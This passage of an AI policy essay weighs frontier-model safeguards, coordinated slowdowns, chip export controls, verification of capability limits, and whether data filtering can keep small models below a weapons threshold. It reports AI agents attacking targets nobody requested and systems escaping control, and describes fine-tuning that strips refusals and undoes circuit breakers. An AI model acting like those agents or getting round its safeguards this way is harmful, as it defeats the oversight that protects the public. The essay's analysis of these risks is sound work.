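*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) groups such measures by whether they prevent a harmful use of AI, stop the use from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. From Toner's list, DNA screening is an example of the first kind, protective equipment of the second, and recovery plans of the third. The paper applies this scheme to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers. It presents adaptation as a complement to changing what models can do, so it does not treat adaptation as a reason to abandon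 thresholds.

Toner also supports holding back the newest models for a while, because this lengthens the buffer. In the water example, suppose utilities need three years to secure their control systems, and that until they finish, open access to Northfield's model or an equally capable one adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. If Northfield releases its model openly at once, attackers have three years of access, which adds 1.2 attacks. If Northfield restricts access and Eastvale catches up a year later, attackers have two years, which adds 0.8. But the delay reduces attacks only if the utilities start work when Northfield's model crosses the threshold. If they wait for Eastvale's release, the same 1.2 attacks are added, a year later.

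An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more strongly for resilience. It calls nonproliferation brittle because that approach depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. But resilience requires thousands of separate organisations to act, and many of them may be slow.

Some dangers are also harder to defend against than others. Google expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm from a stolen model with dangerous cyber abilities, but warns that defences against certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build. Toner acknowledges that buffers could be too short if AI progresses very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She expects adaptation to work less well against AI systems that escape human control,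 because people have no experience with that kind of problem.

### Who can use the other model

"Others have crossed the threshold" can describe very different situations. If a foreign intelligence service builds a model as capable as Northfield's and keeps it on a guarded network, the twenty groups that want to attack water utilities gain nothing. The state might attack a utility itself, but Northfield never expected vetting to stop a state with its own experts. The table shows what Northfield's vetting still achieves in each case.

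| What the other developer does with an equally capable model | Does it help a novice attacker? | What Northfield's vetting still achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A state keeps it secret | No, unless it leaks or the state shares it | As much as before |
| A company uses it only internally | No, unless someone steals it | As much as before |
| A company sells it with comparable safeguards | Only if the attacker gets past them | It denies attackers an easier route |
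| A company sells it to anyone without safeguards | Yes, while the service runs | Very little, until somebody closes or fixes the service |
| A company publishes the weights | Yes, permanently | Very little |

The mootness argument applies fully only to the last two rows, and even there only if the other model is just as good. If Eastvale's model gave each of the twenty groups a 2.5 per cent chance of success instead of 3, open access to Northfield's model would add 20 × 0.005, or 0.1 successful attacks a year. That is five times the limit of one every fifty years, so Northfield's safeguards would still matter.

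A rival state's success can make other duties less useful. For example, a state that has built its own model no longer needs to steal Northfield's, although criminals might still want to. Rival states may also share an interest in keeping the capability from everyone else. In a Brookings essay collection, American and Chinese participants in a long-running dialogue explore whether their governments could cooperate against misuse of AI by groups that no state controls.

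### Accidents add up

An attacker needs only one model, so a single unguarded one can make every other developer's safeguards against misuse ineffective. Accidents are different because each developer adds its own chance of causing one. If Northfield loses control of its AI, the harm is just as great even if Eastvale could have lost control of its own.

If five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 per cent. If one developer halves its own chance to 1 per cent and the others change nothing, the total falls to 1 − (0.98^4 × 0.99), or 8.7 per cent. If all five halved their chances, the total would fall to 4.9 per cent. Cooperation would therefore reduce the risk far more, but one developer acting alone still reduces it by almost a percentage point.

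Google's framework partly reflects this difference. Its list of factors for judging safeguards against misuse includes other companies' models, but the equivalent list for automated research and misaligned AI does not. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its tracked dangers, including AI that improves itself. But for accidents, OpenAI would struggle to meet its condition that relaxing safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

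Anthropic would reply that if a careful company slows down, less careful ones may take the lead and set the pace of development. In the example, the benefit disappears if the other four developers respond by taking slightly more risk, raising their individual chances from 2 to about 2.25 per cent. The case for acting alone therefore depends heavily on how rivals react.

Research on races gives only indirect evidence about this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competing against an opponent chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what the opponent had just done, which suggests that visible restraint can encourage restraint in others. But they also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, so a company that slows down and loses its lead may later be tempted to develop unsafely.

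In a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms face a shared risk of disaster. They can go on racing indefinitely only when the risk is low. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their capabilities from each other. Anthropic has the same difficulty in practice, since it says it will often lack the information to tell whether its promises about competitors apply.

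## The case for holding the line by agreement among states and developers

The mootness argument assumes that a company like Eastvale will sell an equally good model without safeguards. Supporters of an agreement reply that governments and companies could stop Eastvale, or at least slow it down, because very few organisations can build the strongest models. Those organisations also share some of the dangers, since an AI system that escapes its developer's control could harm the developer's own country as easily as any other. The risk of such accidents falls much further if every developer takes more care than if only one does.

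Computing power is the scarce ingredient. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview about chipmaking equipment, roughly estimates that in October 2026 the United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million Nvidia H100 chips and China had about 1 million. It estimates that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of almost another million in South-East Asia. Feith (2026), in testimony to a US Senate committee, called computing power the factor most likely to decide the competition between the two countries.

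### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026) thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for changing course. AI has started to speed up the development of its successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

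The September essay proposes three steps that need not happen in order. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Meanwhile, Amodei wants the United States to withhold advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

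Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns the domestic half of this plan into five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers assess the risks when they start training a frontier model, start using it internally and release it, and they publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test and audit models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
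- Independent evaluators work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator can extend the wait.
- The authorities can halt a model that reaches a certain level of capability without safety and security to match.

Under that last principle, a government could enforce the kind of capability threshold that companies now apply to themselves. The waiting period instead limits how fast models improve, whatever level they have reached. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work would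 come three and a half to five months later than it otherwise would. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run gains only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

Lifland thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. The United States could slow down alone without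 falling behind China if the work takes a year or two, but it would need China's agreement if the work takes a decade.

Some members of Congress would rather ban the most powerful AI systems than slow their development. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

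Anthropic's proposals would cover few companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June framework applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic would eventually replace the compute threshold with capability thresholds because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

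### OpenAI's call for shared limits

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want such limits even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

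These capability thresholds are modeled on Pachocki's limits. They are based on perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the first one depends on how well people can monitor the models. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other companies were taking similar care, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Shared standards would spare a cautious company that disadvantage.

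Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce the limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they also don't specify the role of governments, and that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's perplexity figures. As it stands, the proposal would bind only companies that accept it.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A state may respect a limit because it fears what its rivals would do otherwise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, they have a reason to sabotage the project and can use cyberattacks to do it. Each state knows this and so has a reason to hold back. The paper says it is describing a situation that may soon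 exist, not advocating attacks.

They combine this deterrence between major powers with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other weaker actors. Governments would track advanced chips, companies would guard their models' weights against theft, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. Deterrence alone would do little to stop these weaker actors, because a state can threaten a large data centre but not thousands of laptops running a downloaded model.

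*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a more qualified case for deterrence. It includes deterrence among promising alternatives to a race because both sides slow down, but argues that it would probably delay progress rather than halt it permanently. Threats of sabotage could also escalate into war. If AI projects became hard to sabotage by cyberattack or other covert means, states could only threaten missile strikes, and a state that misjudged its rival's progress might launch them. An unwritten limit makes such a misjudgement more likely, since each side has to guess how far it can go.

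### Chip controls and the remote-access rule

Governments can restrict chips more easily than software, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Until recently, American export rules stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but appeared to let them rent the same chips abroad, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. In March 2025 four engineers, each carrying 15 hard drives, flew 80 terabytes of training data from Beijing to Malaysia, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there to train a model, which it planned to bring back to China.

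A rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts this arrangement. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot escape the rule by splitting a training run between them. Chips already installed abroad can also need a licence if the data centre starts serving such a customer.

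The limit is roughly the combined computing power of 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip manages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, 750 of them would need a little over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. But if training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about two months if they started a year from now, and in 11 days if they started a year later. The rule can therefore keep a developer behind the frontier for much longer than it can keep that developer from reaching any fixed level of capability.

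Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, appears to be among the most exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

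This is a forecast by insiders, and the rule has not yet had its full effect. Some existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule's effect is also hard to separate from that of American companies' measures against unauthorised distillation, which had already helped to delay the next flagship model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer.

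Chip controls affect Chinese developers unevenly. DeepSeek stockpiled Nvidia chips before the export bans, according to Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, and both DeepSeek and Zhipu work with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, expects it to be clear in 2027 whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs close to the standard of leading Western developers. Each year, China has also been importing about 90 advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. ChinaTalk reports that if this continues, China could nearly or fully match the United States in making AI chips within a decade.

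Opponents of strict controls think the controls speed up that transition. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the view that withholding American technology encourages competitors that may eventually surpass it. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that offshore renting had the opposite effect, because it drew Chinese demand away from domestic chipmakers and may have let the United States see what Chinese developers were doing. Washington has not settled on one approach. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, according to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and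 Sergi, 2026).

The remote-access rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing capacity. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over that service.

### Withholding weights and inspecting companies

The US government has already shown that it can quickly restrict a model that runs only on its developer's servers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. They stayed offline for 18 days. Rasser criticises the order as a blunt tool that the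 government used because it had no standard way to evaluate such models.

To keep an open-weight model from spreading, a government would have to forbid its publication beforehand, and even then a developer in another country could publish a comparable model. In a letter reported in *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), Amodei wrote that open models are potentially riskier than closed ones, but that Anthropic had never advocated prohibiting them. This leaves a large gap in his plan, because a Chinese company could train a model just above an agreed threshold and publish its weights without being subject to American evaluations or waiting periods.

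Evaluators who work inside companies can see more than outside testers, including unreleased models and how staff use them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The power to block models described in Amodei's second essay would partly answer that objection. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, because they also want to protect their intellectual property.

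| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed legislation | Large developers under American law | Developers abroad, and small groups that adapt published weights |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Companies that accept them | Companies that refuse |
| Threatened sabotage | Large projects that a rival can find and damage | Hidden or well-defended projects, and groups with copied models |
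| Chip controls | Chinese developers that buy or rent American chips | American companies, and developers with stockpiles or Chinese chips |
| Limits on publishing weights | Developers in countries that adopt them | Developers elsewhere, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Inspection | Companies that governments compel or persuade to admit inspectors | Secret projects, and companies in countries that refuse |

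### What governments have agreed to

Diplomacy has produced ways to talk about AI incidents but no shared limit on capability. Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting such incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

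Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

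Chinese publications treat the danger as real but distrust American plans to contain it. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But the Global Times, a state newspaper that Alberto quotes, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance.

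This is the latecomer's objection, and Amodei's plan gives it some support. A common ceiling on capability would hold back the leader first and let others catch up to the same level. Chip controls instead slow the follower and leave the leader free. A country asked to accept both would be agreeing to stay behind. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib start from this problem in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026). They think China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second, so the United States should threaten trade restrictions to secure limits that bind both countries. Amodei would probably answer that the United States can slow down only if it has a large lead. That holds while there is no agreement, but pursuing that lead makes an agreement harder to reach.

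### Entrenched companies and antitrust law

Smaller companies could have a similar grievance if the leaders wrote the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed to slow it. He accepts that competition pushes companies towards danger, but thinks this is a reason to stop letting them police themselves. Amodei agrees that self-regulation is not a complete solution, and his rules would exempt most smaller companies. But the rules could still protect the leaders if compliance became so expensive that a growing company avoided crossing the threshold, or if the leaders' employees had the most say over which tests counted.

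Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products, and a promise to delay new models can look like such an agreement. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks. A statute would largely avoid the problem, because companies obeying it would not need a private agreement with their rivals.

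### What a verifiable limit would need

Cheating is a harder problem between states than between companies in one country, because no common authority can search both sides' data centres. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100s. That is roughly 3 per cent of China's estimated chips, so inspectors would have to account for at least 97 per cent of them to rule it out. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of equal capability a year later would need only about 5,400 chips, or about 0.5 per cent of today's stock. An agreement will therefore be easier to verify if inspections start early.

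Counting chips requires knowing where they are. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips within 180 days, possibly through regular contact with a server. But a chip's location does not show whether it is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. China already distrusts Nvidia's tracking features and would be unlikely to accept monitoring that only the US government controlled.

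A limit on capability would require testing models as well as counting chips. The two sides would have to agree on a test that both could repeat, which rules out a score based on one company's private code. Inspectors would need access to unreleased models and enough time to draw out abilities that a developer might try to hide, all without learning how to copy the model. If American companies hesitate to show their secrets to evaluators they chose themselves, Chinese and American laboratories will be far more reluctant to show theirs to each other. The states would also have to agree in advance on what happens after a violation, so that the other side doesn't have to either ignore it or abandon the whole agreement.

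Many people inside the companies want governments to start building these tools before agreeing on a slowdown. In a July letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also support this preparation, though they are unsure how serious the danger will be. They favour measures that would do little harm if the fears turned out to be exaggerated, because slowing AI would also delay new medicines and other benefits.

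## Whether a small model can be useful every day without being able to help make weapons

Inspectors might be able to count the chips in large data centres, but they could never check every laptop. A weapons threshold would therefore be much easier to enforce if small models (those that run on a laptop, a phone or a single consumer graphics card) stayed below it. That is realistic only if a model can be useful without being dangerous. If usefulness and danger rise together, lawmakers will have to either restrict the models people use for ordinary work or let anyone download a model that can help make a weapon.

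The danger here is synthesis-level capability, the ability to help someone make a dangerous agent, not just explain it. A model that explains how a toxin harms the body gives the same kind of information as an encyclopaedia. To reach Karnofsky's tripwire, it would have to coach a beginner through the laboratory work.

### What everyday work and weapons work require

Many everyday jobs no longer need a large model. Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, tested three sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a MacBook. The jobs included extracting data from sentences, writing short functions, reading screenshots and answering questions about a long file. Each model ran the same 87 checks twice, once with a "thinking" mode, in which it writes notes before answering, and once without. Every run passed between 80 and 84 checks. Without thinking, the largest model passed only four more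 than the smallest, though its file was three times the size. This was one programmer's test, and the smallest model did badly on some precise work, such as writing text-search patterns. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, the smallest model can also run offline on a phone.

Small models are well suited to drafting, summarising and simple coding because their training text contains huge numbers of similar examples. Mistakes in these tasks also do little harm. If a function doesn't run, for example, the user notices and asks again.

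Helping to make a weapon would depend on knowledge that few documents contain and on advice that stays correct over many steps. A model that passes 84 of 87 separate checks would get through 30 such steps without a mistake only about 35 per cent of the time, if its errors were independent and nobody caught them. An expert would catch many of these errors, but a novice would often miss them.

Much of the work is also physical. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies the risks of biotechnology, explains in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that laboratory troubleshooting often means judging an ambiguous result by eye. Scientists pick up this skill more from lab meetings and hallway conversations than from textbooks.

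### How recall and reasoning change with size

Small models are much worse than large ones at remembering facts, especially obscure ones. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, 72 per cent of the references passed every check. The figure was 63 per cent at 70 billion parameters and 30 per cent at 8 billion. The checkers could verify only 22 of the 215 references produced by a version with 1 billion parameters.

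From 16 of the models, Smith and colleagues derived a formula for a recall score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every reference is real, accurate and relevant:

recall score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.48 × log P + 0.46 × log S − 5.19))

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. Logarithms are base 10. The table applies the formula to the most and least common topics in the study.

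| Parameters | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Shrinking the model from 405 billion parameters to 8 billion cuts the score to about a third on the common topic and about an eighth on the rare one. The formula explains only about 60 per cent of the variation between results, and recalling a reference differs from recalling a laboratory technique. But if hazardous knowledge follows the same pattern, it is among the first knowledge lost as models get smaller.

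Better training methods do not seem to have increased how much factual knowledge a model of a given size can hold. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that a model cannot work out an isolated fact, such as the year an obscure museum was founded, and so has to store it. Li tested open-weight models of different ages on up to 1,400 factual questions and found no measurable improvement over time among models of the same size. Reasoning at a given size has improved, however. Li cites an estimate that models' ability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every three and a half months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion one from 2023.

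Other research finds that recall depends more on size than reasoning does. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning improved mostly between 1 and 8 billion parameters, while recall kept improving in larger models. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that language skills level off at around 5 to 7 billion parameters. A laptop model can therefore write and reason well but recall little about rare subjects. But this also means that small models are quickly getting better at reasoning, which a weapons adviser needs, and that their main remaining weakness may be missing knowledge, which a user can supply.

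### A laptop model and a frontier model compared

Gemma 4 12B has 12 billion parameters, and Google designed it for laptops with at least 16 gigabytes of memory (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*). The table compares it with GPT-5.5, a leading OpenAI model that SecureBio tested in April 2026 with its biological content filter switched off.

| Test | Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.5 |
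|---|---|---|
| Lasn's everyday checks, without thinking | 84 of 87 | Not run, but at most 87 |
| SecureBio's question-and-answer tests of expert biology | No known score | Above every human expert's score |

On the everyday test, the frontier model could have passed at most three more checks than the small model. On the biology tests, the gap is unknown because nobody appears to have published a hazardous-knowledge score for a current laptop model. The formula from Smith and colleagues suggests the gap would be large.

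Gemma's other scores are a reason for caution. Google DeepMind reports that the 12-billion-parameter model answers 78.8 per cent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, while the 31-billion version answers 84.3 per cent. On a test of longer customer-service tasks, the two models score 69 and 77 per cent. The smallest Gemma 4 model, which runs on phones, scores 43 per cent on the science test and 25 per cent on the longer tasks. A phone model still seems far from giving synthesis-level help, but it would be unwise to assume the same of a laptop model without testing it.

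Models that run on laptops are also improving quickly. Inkling 2 Mini, a newer model that can run in 13 to 15 gigabytes of memory when compressed, scored far above the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on a test of coding agents, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bより高性能なアメリカ製オープンモデル「Inkling 2 Mini」が公開される＆メモリ16GBで実行できる量子化版も登場*.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove dangerous material before training instead of relying on small models to forget rare facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, about the right size for a laptop. The researchers listed terms common in writing about hazardous biology, and their stricter filter removed any document that contained at least two of them, which was about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training.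 A gentler version sent some flagged documents to a second program, which put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer on the original test scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model.

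The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a narrow set of texts. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific writing, whereas earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the whole attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might cost more.

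A small model has plenty of room for such material. Li cites estimates that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or at least 24 billion bits for a 12-billion-parameter model. The attack used each of its texts twice in training, so the texts contained about 150 million tokens. Even uncompressed, at 16 bits a token, they would take up only a tenth of that space. Small size limits how many subjects a model can cover well, but someone can still train it to cover one of them.

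*Deep Ignorance* is good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge without harming everyday skills. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the unfiltered model was not dangerous either. The researchers stopped training it once it passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio test, and it was less capable than other open models of its size. Nobody has shown publicly that filtering can remove synthesis-level ability from a model that would otherwise have it.

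Anthropic's published result is more modest. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing scores 25 per cent, so the model's advantage over chance fell by a third. Its scores for prose, code and general knowledge did not fall significantly. Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged its performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

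A more precise filter may do less damage to a model's other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

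Filtering also worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because current laptop models are several times larger than any that Rathi and Radford trained. *DETER* (2026) filters out medical knowledge and also trains the model against it, which makes the knowledge harder to restore. But its largest model has about 1 billion parameters, and the paper warns that the trends may not hold for larger models or truly hazardous abilities.

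### OpenAI's attempt to make an open model dangerous

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They tested only gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, and not gpt-oss-20b, which is closer to the size a laptop can run.

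They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to make it better at biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data. Some of the data taught it to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it lagged furthest behind experts.

The altered gpt-oss-120b answered written biology questions well but fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reached the same conclusion about the altered model.

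This suggests that in mid-2025 a model could be useful for everyday work and remain below a weapons threshold even after a well-funded attack. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because an attacker can now start from a much better small model. OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing gpt-oss, but outside tests by SecureBio also put the altered model at about o3's level.

One result seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. The formula from Smith and colleagues suggests why. Recall depends on the logarithm of the amount written about a topic, so halving that amount lowers the recall score by less than 0.04. A developer probably has to remove nearly all the material on a subject to make a model ignorant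 of it.

### When someone supplies the missing knowledge

A filtered model can still use information given to it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A web search could supply the same kind of text.

The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a form of extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking in an unfiltered model. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology and also supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked, alone or combined.

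O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search can find the information, the attacker could run the search without a model, so the model adds little. Their questions partly support this argument. They designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so passing shows only that a model can read. A developer would not want to remove that ability, because reading a document and answering questions about it is one of the most useful everyday skills.

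But search can help a model more than this reply suggests. OpenAI gave its altered model a browser because earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. A novice with a search engine might not know what to look for, but a capable model might find ten relevant papers, notice where they disagree and explain which one applies to the novice's problem. If small models keep getting better at reasoning, filtering will offer less protection against anything available online. It will still help with knowledge that is rarely written down, because a search cannot supply that either.

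A developer that runs the model on its own servers can instead filter the model for everyone and give vetted scientists access to a separate database of sensitive information. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

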